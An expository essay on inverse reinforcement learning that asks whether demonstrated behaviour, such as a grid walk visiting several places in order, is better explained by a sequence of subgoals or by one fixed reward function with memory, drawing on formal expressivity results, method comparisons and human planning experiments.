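# Explaining demonstrated behaviour with several subgoals instead of a single reward function

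## Inferring goals from behaviour: the basic setting

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the researcher starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. The literature calls the observed agent the expert, however well it performs, and a recorded sequence of its states and actions a demonstration.

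Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), tested several IRL methods on a walk through a 20 by 20 grid with some walls. The walker starts at square (10, 1), visits (19, 9), (10, 17) and (2, 9) in that order, and returns to (10, 1). Most people would probably say the walker wanted to reach each of the three places in turn and then return to its start. Most IRL methods cannot give an answer of that form, because they fit a single reward function to the whole walk.

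### The decision process

IRL methods usually describe the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the most popular model by far. An MDP is a list of five things:

(S, A, T, γ, R)

S is the set of states, here the 400 squares. A is the set of actions, here a step in any of eight directions or staying put. T gives the transition probabilities, where T(s, a, s′) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In Michini and How's model, a step goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

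R(s) is the reward for being in state s, though some versions attach rewards to actions as well. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the walker's grid, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, compared with less than 0.003% at γ = 0.9.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its usual form it gives the probability of each action in each state:

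π(a | s)

The formula above describes only policies that are both Markov and stationary. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines a policy more generally, as a mapping from everything the agent has observed so far to a distribution over actions. A policy is Markov if that distribution depends only on the latest state, and stationary if the mapping does not change over time.

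The value function gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π from then on:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s, π ]

The Q-value is the same quantity for an agent that first takes some particular action a, whatever π would have recommended, and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′), with the sum running over all states s′

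In each state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value. An asterisk marks the optimal policy's values, as in Q∗(s, a).

### Why the inverse problem has too many answers

The goal of IRL is to find a reward function that explains an expert's observed state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (s_N, a_N) in an MDP whose reward function is unknown. A natural test is whether the best policy for that reward function would choose the same actions as the expert.

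A reward function can pass the test and still be useless. If every square on the walker's grid has a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the walker collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 wherever it starts and whatever it does. All nine actions therefore have the same Q-value in every square, so every possible walk is optimal. IRL is a rather extreme case of an ill-posed problem, meaning one whose data do not determine a single solution.

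Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Oh derives their condition in a few lines in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. R(s) is the same for every action available in s, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. The expert's action must therefore lead, on average, to next states of at least as high a value as any other action would. A constant reward meets this requirement with equality in every state.

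Ruling out constant reward functions still leaves many that fit the same behaviour. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. These changes are harmless because they only express the same preferences on a different scale, but other ambiguities are not harmless. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a four-state example in which the expert keeps returning to a state s₁. Its chosen action there leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4, to s₂ with probability 0.3 and to s₃ with probability 0.3. The expert may be returning because it likes s₁, but it may equally want to reach s₂ or s₃ and be using s₁ to get there. All three explanations are reasonable, and each gives the expert a different goal.

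More data of the same kind would not help, because even perfect knowledge of the optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make this point and show that, if the expert's choices follow a particular random pattern, the reward can be identified from demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. This requires the expert to have the same reward in both conditions.

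The ambiguity also affects how researchers score their methods. Arora and Doshi advise against comparing the inferred reward function with the true one number by number, because rewards on different scales can produce identical behaviour. They recommend comparing the value that the two resulting policies earn under the true reward, a measure known as inverse learning error. This is a sensible measure of performance, but an error of zero shows only that the learned policy does as well as the expert's in the tested environment, and the inferred goal may still be wrong.

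Inferring the wrong goal matters for systems meant to learn what people want because these systems use the inferred reward to act in situations that nobody demonstrated. Arora and Doshi count transfer to a changed environment as an advantage of reward functions over policies, but a wrong reward function transfers just as easily.

### Experts who do not always choose the best action

Real experts are not perfectly optimal, and an observer who insists that they are will reject a good explanation over one bad step. The usual remedy is the softmax choice rule, under which an action becomes exponentially more likely as its Q-value rises:

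P(a | s) = exp(β Q∗(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q∗(s, b)), with the sum running over all actions b

The parameter β says how reliably the expert chooses well.

Suppose the walker stands at a fork and wants to reach a square with a reward of 1, where the run ends. Going left takes two steps and going right takes four. Steps never fail, and γ = 0.9. Then Q∗(left) = 0.9² = 0.81 and Q∗(right) = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. At β = 0 the Q-values have no effect, and the walker goes left half the time. It goes left 54% of the time at β = 1 and 82% of the time at β = 10, and at β = 50 it almost never goes right.

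The rule removes one ambiguity from the inverse problem. Under a constant reward, the walker on the grid would take each of its nine actions with probability 1/9, so a constant reward amounts to the hypothesis that the walker moves at random. Any reward function that makes the observed steps more likely than that explains them better. But the rule does not remove the other ambiguities, and it adds a small one, because doubling every reward and halving β gives exactly the same probabilities. Only the product of the rewards and β affects behaviour, so an expert who has strong preferences but chooses carelessly looks the same as one who has weaker preferences and chooses more carefully.

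### How the classical methods choose a reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced feature matching. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s). For a car, the features might record whether it has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of each feature, so the policy's value is w · μ(π). A learner whose feature expectations are close to the expert's will therefore receive nearly as much reward as the expert under any weights of bounded size, including the unknown true weights. The algorithm alternates between finding the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is small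 enough. This guarantees good performance without having to identify the correct reward, and Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may not recover the expert's reward function.

Maximum margin planning, by contrast, chooses a single set of weights. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, required the demonstrated path to score better than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how much the alternative differs from it. In the simplest version, the difference is the number of states that the alternative visits and the teacher did not. The method prefers small weights that meet this requirement, and it penalises violations rather than forbidding them. All-zero weights do badly because they give every path the same score. In one experiment, the method was given two kinds of example path over the same terrain, one that kept to the road and one that looked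 more like an attempt to stay hidden, and it learned to score the terrain differently from each. A weakness of the method is that some behaviour is not clearly the best under any reward function. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this happens quite often, either because the expert is imperfect or because the model of the world leaves out part of what the expert was responding to.

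A Bayesian method keeps many candidates and weighs them. Ramachandran and Amir start from a prior, a probability for each reward function before any data, and update it using the softmax rule:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(a_N | s_N, R)

The prior now breaks ties between reward functions. If most states probably do not matter, a prior that favours rewards near zero is suitable. For a planning problem with a few goal states, a suggested prior favours very high and very low rewards. The result is a distribution over reward functions, which suits the four-state example, where three goals remain possible. If the learner must act, the policy that is optimal for the average reward function has the lowest expected loss. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since testing a candidate reward function means solving the MDP for it. Later work has tried to reduce this computation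 while keeping the framework. For example, the ValueWalk algorithm in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is still designed to produce a distribution over reward functions.

The maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues chooses the least committal of the many ways to match the expert's features. When actions have deterministic outcomes, it gives each whole path a probability proportional to exp(θ · f), where f is the feature totals along the path and θ is the reward weights. Paths with equal reward are therefore equally likely, which the softmax rule above does not guarantee because it compares actions one state at a time. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first step. The softmax rule splits the first choice evenly, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, while maximum entropy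 gives each route a third.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Its predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 77.3% for the per-action softmax and 75.3% for maximum margin planning. The differences are statistically significant but not large. Maximum causal entropy, a refinement for worlds with chance events, had become the most popular formulation of IRL by 2022, according to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

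### The premise they share

All of these methods assume that a single reward function, fixed over time, underlies the data. Michini and How note that this assumption is usually implicit, and Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, call it "rather restrictive". Ramachandran and Amir state a version of it explicitly by assuming that the expert follows a stationary policy, which does not change with time or with what the expert has already done and seen.

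These methods assume that the expert has one reward function throughout, though some of their features can look like exceptions. The Bayesian posterior covers many reward functions, but only because the observer is uncertain which one the expert has. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm may return a mixture of policies, but the learner draws one at the start of a run and keeps to it. The taxi study comes closer to a real exception, since every trip has its own destination, but Ziebart and colleagues treated that destination as a known part of each trip's MDP and learned one set of road preferences for all drivers and trips. They also discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or "too cyclic", so journeys like the walker's were probably rare among the rest.

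The walker stands on (10, 1) twice, once before its three visits and once after them. A stationary policy must give each action the same probability both times. Michini and How tried three classical methods on these demonstrations, and none converged.

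## What one fixed reward function can and cannot express

Under the single-reward assumption, the expert's reward function stays fixed over time, depends only on the state that the observer records, and is the same in every demonstration. A method can drop one of these claims and keep the others, so it helps to know which of them a given behaviour contradicts. Two kinds of behaviour cause trouble: a closed loop like the walker's, and a path that crosses itself and leaves the crossing in a different direction the second time.

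Giving each demonstration its own reward function helps when separate demonstrations conflict, but it does not help with either case above, because both can occur within a single demonstration. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Suppose the demonstrations include straight walks in all four directions from every square. A shared reward function can make all of these walks optimal only if the four moves are equally good everywhere, and then a zigzag is as good as a straight line. Using a separate reward function for each walk, such as a reward of 1 for every step north, avoids this problem.

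### The closed loop

Call the squares of the loop x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, after which the walker is back at x₀. Suppose that moves never fail, that the walker can stay where it is, as it can in Michini and How's grid, and that the reward depends only on the square. Let M be the highest reward on the loop. A walker who stays on a square with that reward earns

M + γM + γ²M + … = M / (1 − γ)

A walker who starts from the same square and goes round the loop forever also earns M at first, but no later square gives it more than M. Staying is therefore at least as good as going round. The two are equal only if every square on the loop has a reward of M, in which case the walker gains nothing by moving. So a reward that depends only on the square can never make the loop strictly better than every alternative.

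Real walkers may go round only once, and they may choose imperfectly. Neither fact rescues the state-only reward. At any square xᵢ of the loop, the advantage of moving on over staying is

Q∗(xᵢ, move on) − Q∗(xᵢ, stay) = γ [V∗(xᵢ₊₁) − V∗(xᵢ)]

These advantages add up to zero around the loop, because the last square is also the first. If moving on is strictly better than staying at one square, it must be strictly worse at another. Under the softmax choice rule, the odds of moving on rather than staying multiply to 1 around the loop, so the product of the probabilities of moving on equals the product of the probabilities of staying. At each square, the two probabilities multiply to at most 1/4. A lap of n steps with no pause or detour therefore has probability at most 1/2ⁿ, whatever the rewards and however large β is. The walker's lap takes at least 34 steps, so with reliable moves its probability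 would be less than one in 17 billion.

The first argument still holds when moves are unreliable, as long as staying is reliable, but M must then be the highest reward on any square the walker's policy can lead it to. Removing the stay action also makes little difference. Šošić and colleagues use a grid with eight moves and no way to stand still, but a walker with reliable moves could step back and forth between two neighbouring squares. If it chooses the neighbouring pair on the loop with the largest value of R(x) + γR(x′), it earns at least as much as it would by going round. The argument fails only where the agent can neither stop nor turn back, as on a one-way circular track.

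A reward on states and actions can favour going round the loop over pausing. If the walker gets 1 for the forward step at each square of the loop and 0 for everything else, going round earns 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total, and every pause lowers that total. The same construction works beyond loops. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any stationary policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal under some reward function of this kind, and they call the question "rather trivial" when put this way.

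Such a reward function can be a copy of the policy, listing the right action for each square without explaining why the walker goes there. A single rewarded step cannot replace the list, because the walker could take that step, go back, and take it again every two moves. The loop needs rewards or penalties along much of its length, although four places would be enough to describe it. Šošić and colleagues object that encoding such tasks in one global reward function requires a comparatively large number of redundant state-action rewards.

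### A path that crosses itself

Now suppose the walker goes north through a square x, curves round, comes back to x and leaves to the west. Rewards on actions no longer solve the problem. The reward function is the same on both visits, and so are the Q-values. If north was the best action on the first visit and west on the second, the two actions must have the same Q-value at x.

This tie has odd consequences. Suppose the northern circuit takes k steps and earns a discounted total of G before the walker returns to x. If every choice on the path is optimal and moves never fail, then

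V∗(x) = G + γᵏ V∗(x), and therefore V∗(x) = G / (1 − γᵏ)

The right-hand side is the value of repeating the northern circuit forever. A walker with this reward function is therefore indifferent between repeating the circuit forever, going round once and then heading west, and skipping it. The reward function permits the observed path but gives no reason to go north exactly once. Allowing for mistakes with the softmax choice rule doesn't fix this. The probabilities of north and west at x sum to at most 1, so the observed pair of choices is most likely when each has probability one half.

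Šošić and colleagues conclude that an agent with fixed intentions would act differently on returning to a state only if it behaved suboptimally. Ties between actions are a small exception, but they require the rewards to balance exactly. The walker's loop poses the same problem if the walker stops after one lap, because it must leave (10, 1) on its first visit and stay there on its second. The policy-copying reward works only if the walker keeps looping forever.

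Both cases are easy to explain if the reward function can change. The walker first wants to reach a place to the north and, once it arrives, a place to the west.

### Adding memory to the state

The main objection to this solution is that the reward function may not need to change, because the observer may have described the state too narrowly. Michini and How accept that a single reward function could generate the loop, but they say it would have to be significantly more complex, for example by including temporal elements. The standard way to do this is state augmentation, which adds information about the past to the state so that one fixed reward function can depend on it.

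For the loop, let the state be the walker's square and whichever of the four places it visited last. The reward is 1 for the combinations below and 0 for all others.

| Last place visited | Square with a reward of 1 |
|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (19, 9) |
| (19, 9) | (10, 17) |
| (10, 17) | (2, 9) |
| (2, 9) | (10, 1) |

The 400 squares and four possible memories make 1,600 states. The reward function never changes, yet the walker always has a reason to head for the next place. If moves never failed and no walls blocked the way, a walker who started at (10, 1) and went round for ever would earn about 11.2 at γ = 0.99, while one who stayed at the start would earn nothing.

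The memory must change on the step after the walker arrives, so that a walker who stays at (19, 9) collects its reward only once. If the memory changed on arrival, the walker could stay in the rewarded combination of square and memory, and the proof about the closed loop would apply to the 1,600 states as it did to the 400 squares.

The crossing path requires remembering only whether the walker has already been to the northern place, so 800 states are enough. More generally, the memory can count how many subgoals the walker has reached, so a sequence of k subgoals multiplies the number of states by k. Counting also allows the same place to appear twice in a sequence. Tasks without a fixed order need more states, because the memory must record which places the walker has visited. Ten places in any order give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible memories and 409,600 states.

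A reward machine attaches the memory to the reward function. According to Skalse and Abate, Icarte and colleagues proposed this in *Reward Machines* (2022) after pointing out that ordinary reward functions cannot express certain tasks. The machine is an automaton, which has a finite number of modes and fixed rules for switching between them. The walker's machine would have four modes, one for each row of the table, and would switch when the walker reached the place in that row. To plan ahead, the walker would still have to track both its square and the mode, so the count stays at 1,600.

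A fixed reward function can therefore explain the loop and the crossing path if the state includes memory. But if that memory includes the number of steps taken so far, no state ever recurs, and a reward for copying the demonstrated action in each state makes any walk optimal. Subgoals have the same weakness, since placing a new subgoal on the next square at each step would also fit any walk. Neither explanation is informative without a limit on how much memory or how many subgoals it can use.

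### Why a rational agent's policy would vary over time

An MDP whose dynamics and reward stay constant always has an optimal policy that is stationary. Šošić and colleagues therefore argue that if the dynamics are constant, and the agent is rational and knows its environment completely, its policy can plausibly vary over time for only two reasons. Either its reward function changes, or its decisions depend on something missing from the observer's description of the state.

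The state may omit something the agent sees because the observer cannot see it. A researcher may also leave something out deliberately because the agent's actions do not affect it, such as a strategy the agent chose before it started. For example, the walker might carry a card listing the places to visit and tick them off as it goes. An observer who sees the card can include it in the state and fit one reward function, but one who sees only the squares will find that the walker's policy changes from one leg to the next.

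When the extra information is available, Šošić and colleagues regard the two approaches as equivalent descriptions of the same policy. The observer can add the information to the state and assign a subgoal to each augmented state, or leave the state alone and let the subgoal change over time. This equivalence is convincing, but the argument leading to it assumes that the agent is rational and fully informed. An agent that makes a mistake or learns that a road is closed may also change direction while its reward function stays the same.

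### What the formal results rule out

Several papers ask which tasks have a suitable Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. The most general answer comes from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The reward hypothesis is Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, they correspond to a utility function u. The reward for a step t after a history h can then be the amount by which the step raises utility:

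r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

This always works, but the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. With nine actions per step, a lap of 34 steps has more than 10³² possible action sequences, and a reward on histories could be different for each one. The walker's table needs only four memories. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with limited resources may not be able to compute a reward that requires complete memory.

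For a Markov reward, they prove that a fifth axiom is both necessary and sufficient. It guarantees that the utility of a step t followed by a continuation h has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here the discount γ(t) may vary with the step but is never negative, so an earlier step can weaken or erase a preference between two continuations but cannot reverse it. The crossing path contains a reversal. Before going north, the walker prefers to leave x to the north, and afterwards it prefers to leave to the west. The path violates the axiom because of this reversal rather than its complexity, since a very long and winding path that never reverses a preference would satisfy the axiom.

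Abel and colleagues reach a negative result with a different argument. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and prove that under each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their clearest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat the same action must also be optimal. Bowling and colleagues report that later work resolved this example with a simple construction of new states. Memory would help because an agent that remembers its first choice can avoid repeating it.

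Another, less troubling example of theirs requires a reward function that ranks one policy above another when the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical behaviour, so Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption. Excluding them loses very little when inferring goals from demonstrations, because no recording could show the difference.

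Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it calculates how often the agent would visit each state under each acceptable policy and under every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It then uses linear programming to look for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and strictly better than the others. They tested it on small environments, usually with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one rose as the policies in a set became less alike. This suggests that the failures are not confined to contrived examples, though random sets of policies are probably a poor guide to the tasks people have.

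Skalse and Abate require the reward function to rank every policy correctly, not just identify the best one, because learning algorithms in complex environments rarely find the best policy. By this standard, an agent with several objectives has an equivalent single reward only if its objectives combine as a weighted sum. An agent that cares mainly about whichever objective is doing worst generally has no such reward, because its best choice may depend on how much reward it has already collected for each objective. An observer could think such an agent is switching goals even though its overall objective never changes.

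All of these impossibility results assume a fixed description of the state. Augmenting the state with memory removes some of the limits. In one example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received. No Markov policy can do this with the original states, but one can if the state includes the first reward.

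An agent may want to maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a threshold. Bowling and colleagues show that such preferences can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, in which case even a reward on whole histories cannot express them. Memory also doesn't help with instructions about what must remain possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward function can express such a task in any one known environment but not in all environments at once. Abel and colleagues prove similarly that, for the kinds of task they study, a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Sharing a reward function across demonstrations is therefore a stronger assumption when the demonstrations come from different environments.

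*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, under the reward hypothesis, a reward function can encode only goals for which the agent can compare any two outcomes and measure them on a common scale. The walker's table meets this requirement by giving all four places a reward of 1. However, any four positive numbers would produce the same optimal walk, because only the next place has a reward at any moment. The walk therefore gives no evidence about whether the walker values (19, 9) more than (10, 17).

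### Where several subgoals and one reward with memory differ

When the subgoals are a sequence of single squares, the two descriptions give the same optimal behaviour. Let T be the number of steps the walker takes to reach its current subgoal. A walker with a single-goal reward maximises the expected value of γᵀ multiplied by the value of arriving. A walker with the augmented reward does the same, but its value of arriving includes the places still to come. This value is positive and does not depend on the route, so it does not affect which route is best. Under the softmax choice rule, it does affect how reliably the walker appears to choose the best route, but a different β for each leg can account for this, so we cannot tell from a recording of the walker's squares which description is right.

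However, the descriptions require different things of the observer. The table for the augmented reward already contains the four places in the right order, but the purpose was to find those places. Someone has to decide what the state should record before a classical IRL method can use the augmented state, so Šošić and colleagues call such additions task-dependent. A method that looks for subgoals tries to infer the places from the demonstrations.

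The two approaches also differ in how much computation planning takes. Šošić and colleagues estimate that solving an MDP by value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, takes computation proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. By this estimate, the problem with 1,600 states takes 16 times as much computation as one with 400, while four separate single-goal problems take only four times as much. The comparison assumes that the observer knows the four places. Otherwise, it must solve a single-goal problem for every candidate place.

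Behaviour also differs when a subgoal is a set of states and the expert can choose among them. Suppose an expert must pass through either of two doors and then reach a desk. The near door is 3 steps away and leaves 10 steps to the desk, while the far door is 5 steps away and leaves only 2. An expert whose current reward is only for reaching a door takes the near one. Now suppose an expert with memory gets a reward of 1 for the first door it reaches and another 1 for the desk, where the run ends. At γ = 0.9, this expert takes the far door, which is worth 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁷ ≈ 1.07, compared with 0.9³ + 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.98 for the near door. Repeatedly choosing the far door would therefore be evidence that an expert was already taking the desk into account.

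## The argument for several subgoals, premise by premise

A fixed reward function with the right memory can produce the same optimal walk as a sequence of subgoals. The case for subgoals therefore needs more than a list of things that a single reward function cannot express. Michini and How argue mainly from economy, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A single reward function that explains a complicated task must itself be complicated.
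2. Finding a complicated reward function is expensive, because it has many parameters and because the observer must solve the MDP to test each candidate.
3. If the observer divides the behaviour into parts, a much simpler reward function can explain each part.
4. The divided explanation is therefore preferable.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues repeat this reasoning almost unchanged in their survey. Šošić and colleagues start from a similar idea, that even a single demonstration is explained more efficiently in parts than as a whole. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that dividing the behaviour adds less complexity to the explanation than it removes.

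### Complicated tasks and complicated rewards

Complicated behaviour can come from a complicated environment. Suppose the exit of a maze has a reward of 1 and every other square has a reward of 0. The shortest route may turn fifty times because of the walls, even though only the exit is rewarded.

A reward function can also be simple because it uses a few good features. In one of their tests, Michini and How gave the expert a reward that was a weighted sum of six features, each measuring the distance to a particular square. Six randomly chosen weights therefore fixed the reward of all 400 squares. They gave several methods five demonstrations of 15 actions each and counted how often the learned policy disagreed with the expert's recorded actions. Feature matching, maximum margin planning and both versions of their own subgoal method, Bayesian nonparametric IRL (BNIRL), reached the same minimum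 disagreement within 20 iterations, while Bayesian IRL took about 100. Using subgoals therefore didn't improve accuracy on this task, but it didn't reduce it either, even though the expert wasn't following any.

It is fair to object that somebody had to choose the six features, but Michini and How's loop test suggests that good features are not enough for single-reward methods. They placed distance features on the four squares that the walker was visiting, which gave those methods the right places in advance, and the methods still failed to converge. The proof about closed loops explains why, since it covers every reward that depends only on the square.

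The first premise is therefore false as a general claim about complicated tasks. It is much more plausible for tasks in which the expert's preferences reverse along the way, so that the expert leaves a place it was recently trying to reach. These tasks can be simple to describe, like the walker's.

### What the search costs

A typical IRL method solves the MDP again each time it adjusts the reward function's parameters, with no fixed limit on the number of rounds. BNIRL avoids this repetition by allowing only squares the expert visited to be subgoals. It solves a single-goal problem for each of those squares at the start, then looks up the results.

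Michini and How timed the methods on the six-feature task. The last column below combines their timings with 100 iterations for Bayesian IRL and 20 for the others.

| Method | Set-up (seconds) | Each iteration (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNIRL | 15.3 | 0.21 | 19.5 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.41 | 1.16 | 23.6 |
| Feature matching | 0.42 | 1.65 | 33.4 |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.56 | 3.27 | 328 |

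Michini and How had not optimised their code and present the timings only as general trends. They describe the overall computation as similar, and the totals are fairly close except for Bayesian IRL's. They expect BNIRL to have a larger advantage when the state space is large and the demonstrations are short, because it solves one problem per visited state, however many iterations it needs. The advantage would shrink if the demonstrations covered most of the state space.

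This saving may not come from dividing the behaviour. BNIRL is fast because it has a short list of very simple candidates, and a method that looked for one fixed goal could use the same list. Dividing the behaviour adds another search, because each step must be assigned to a subgoal. There are 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, ways to assign 60 steps to three subgoals, far too many to check. BNIRL therefore uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one assignment or one subgoal at a time while holding everything else fixed. Each redraw needs only the stored Q-values. Michini and How prove that the samples eventually follow the correct distribution if their model is right, but they do not prove how quickly this happens.

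Even if the method saves computing time, that is a reason to use it, not evidence about the expert. A faster algorithm for single reward functions would weaken the second premise without changing what the expert wanted.

### Simple parts and the price of dividing

The third premise is almost trivial, because a new subgoal at every step would fit any walk. It is interesting only if a few subgoals are enough. One way to check this is to measure how much information each explanation requires.

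Picking one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits. A 60-step walk to three squares on the 400-square grid has nine possible actions at each step.

| What the observer must state | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The three subgoals | 3 × log₂ 400 | 26 |
| Which subgoal applies, chosen freely at every step | 60 × log₂ 3 | 95 |
| Which subgoal applies, given by two switch points | 2 × log₂ 60 | 12 |
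| The actions themselves, with no explanation | 60 × log₂ 9 | 190 |

A reward function with a separate value for each of the 400 squares would take more than twice as many bits as writing down what the walker did, even at one bit per value. The three subgoals and two switch points take 38 bits, compared with 121 bits for the three subgoals and a free choice at each step.

These figures leave out the information needed to recover the exact actions, because a subgoal makes some actions likely without determining them. If the softmax policy gives each recorded action a probability of 0.8, the actions take another 0.32 bits per step, or 19 bits in total. The full description then takes 57 bits if the walker keeps each subgoal until a switch point, which is 133 fewer than the bare list of actions, and 140 bits if the subgoal may change at any step, which is only 50 fewer. With six subgoals and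 a free choice at every step, the subgoals and labels alone would take 207 bits, more than the bare list of actions.

So most of the reduction in bits comes from assuming that goals persist. BNIRL does not assume this. Its prior over partitions is the Chinese restaurant process, in which each step joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a parameter η. This prior favours large groups but does not depend on the order of the steps. With η = 1, dividing 60 steps into three groups of 20 takes about 102 bits, whether each group is an unbroken run or the walker appears to switch goals constantly. BNIRL therefore needs roughly as many bits as choosing each step's label freely, even for a walker with perfectly steady goals.

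The comparison with 400 free values also overstates how much information a single reward function needs. A reward that is positive on three squares and zero elsewhere takes the same 26 bits as three subgoals. It fails only because the walker could stay on one of those squares, and adding the last place visited to the state prevents this. With that addition, the fixed reward still takes about 26 bits, because it only has to list the three squares in order. It needs no switch points, but neither does a subgoal model that moves to the next subgoal on arrival. Compactness is therefore a reason to prefer persistent subgoals to a table of unrelated values, but it gives no clear reason to prefer them to a fixed reward with suitable memory.

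How many subgoals a description needs also depends on where they may lie. Šošić and colleagues describe an agent that heads for a goal, gets distracted for a while and then resumes its original plan. BNIRL only allows subgoals at states the agent visited, so it cannot use the real goal if the recording stops before the agent arrives. The observer may then need one subgoal for the point where the distraction began, one for the distraction and one for the end of the recording. Without this restriction, the goal and the distraction are enough, and the description shows the agent returning to its plan.

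Physical demonstrations can also have short descriptions. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, applied BNIRL to the motion of a disabled quadrotor helicopter that a person moved by hand. The method found four subgoals, and a working quadrotor then flew the manoeuvre using them as waypoints. A successor method for continuous states found six subgoals in a 30-second drive of a remote-controlled car. These results are encouraging, but flight and driving manoeuvres have fairly obvious turning points, and other human activities may not divide so neatly.

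### Descriptions of behaviour and plans in the mind

"Preferable" could mean two things in the argument's conclusion. Subgoals may be preferable because they describe the behaviour compactly, which helps an observer predict or reproduce it, or because the expert was in fact trying to reach them. Michini and How seem to intend both meanings, since they use subgoals to predict actions and to identify which states matter to the demonstrator.

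Šošić and colleagues report that their method outperformed its competitors even when the expert's true reward was dense and so did not consist of subgoals. This favours the method, but it also means that a subgoal model can predict well when the expert has no such subgoals, so good predictions do not establish that the expert has them.

The number of subgoals is open to a similar doubt. Šošić and colleagues point out that the softmax parameter β, which sets how reliable the expert is assumed to be, also affects how finely the method divides the behaviour. An observer who assumes a careful expert will tend to explain a small detour with another subgoal, whereas one who assumes a careless expert can treat it as a slip. If subgoals only describe the behaviour, the observer can adjust β until the predictions are good. But if the expert had the subgoals in mind, there is a correct number of them,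 and the observer needs evidence beyond the length of the description to find it.

### Evidence that people plan through subgoals

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which people learn an unfamiliar layout and then plan routes through it. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, first asked which subgoals would help an agent most across many tasks in the same environment. In a simulated building with several rooms, an agent with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways learned the shortest path much faster than one without routines. An agent with routines for reaching the corners learned much more slowly than either, so badly chosen subgoals can be worse than none.

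They then proved that the subgoals that make new solutions easiest to find also give the shortest code for the solutions to all the tasks together. This links compact description to useful planning, but the result concerns a whole set of tasks, and an IRL method is often given data from only one. The shortest description of a single walk may use places that would be useless for any other journey.

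To find out whether people discover such subgoals, Solway and colleagues taught 40 participants the layout of a ten-location town without a map, showing them only which locations were next to each other. Every location had three neighbours, so none stood out, but the town consisted of two clusters joined by a single link. The participants then chose a site for a bus stop they could ride to from anywhere during a series of deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, they chose the two locations at the link 4.4 times as often as the others.

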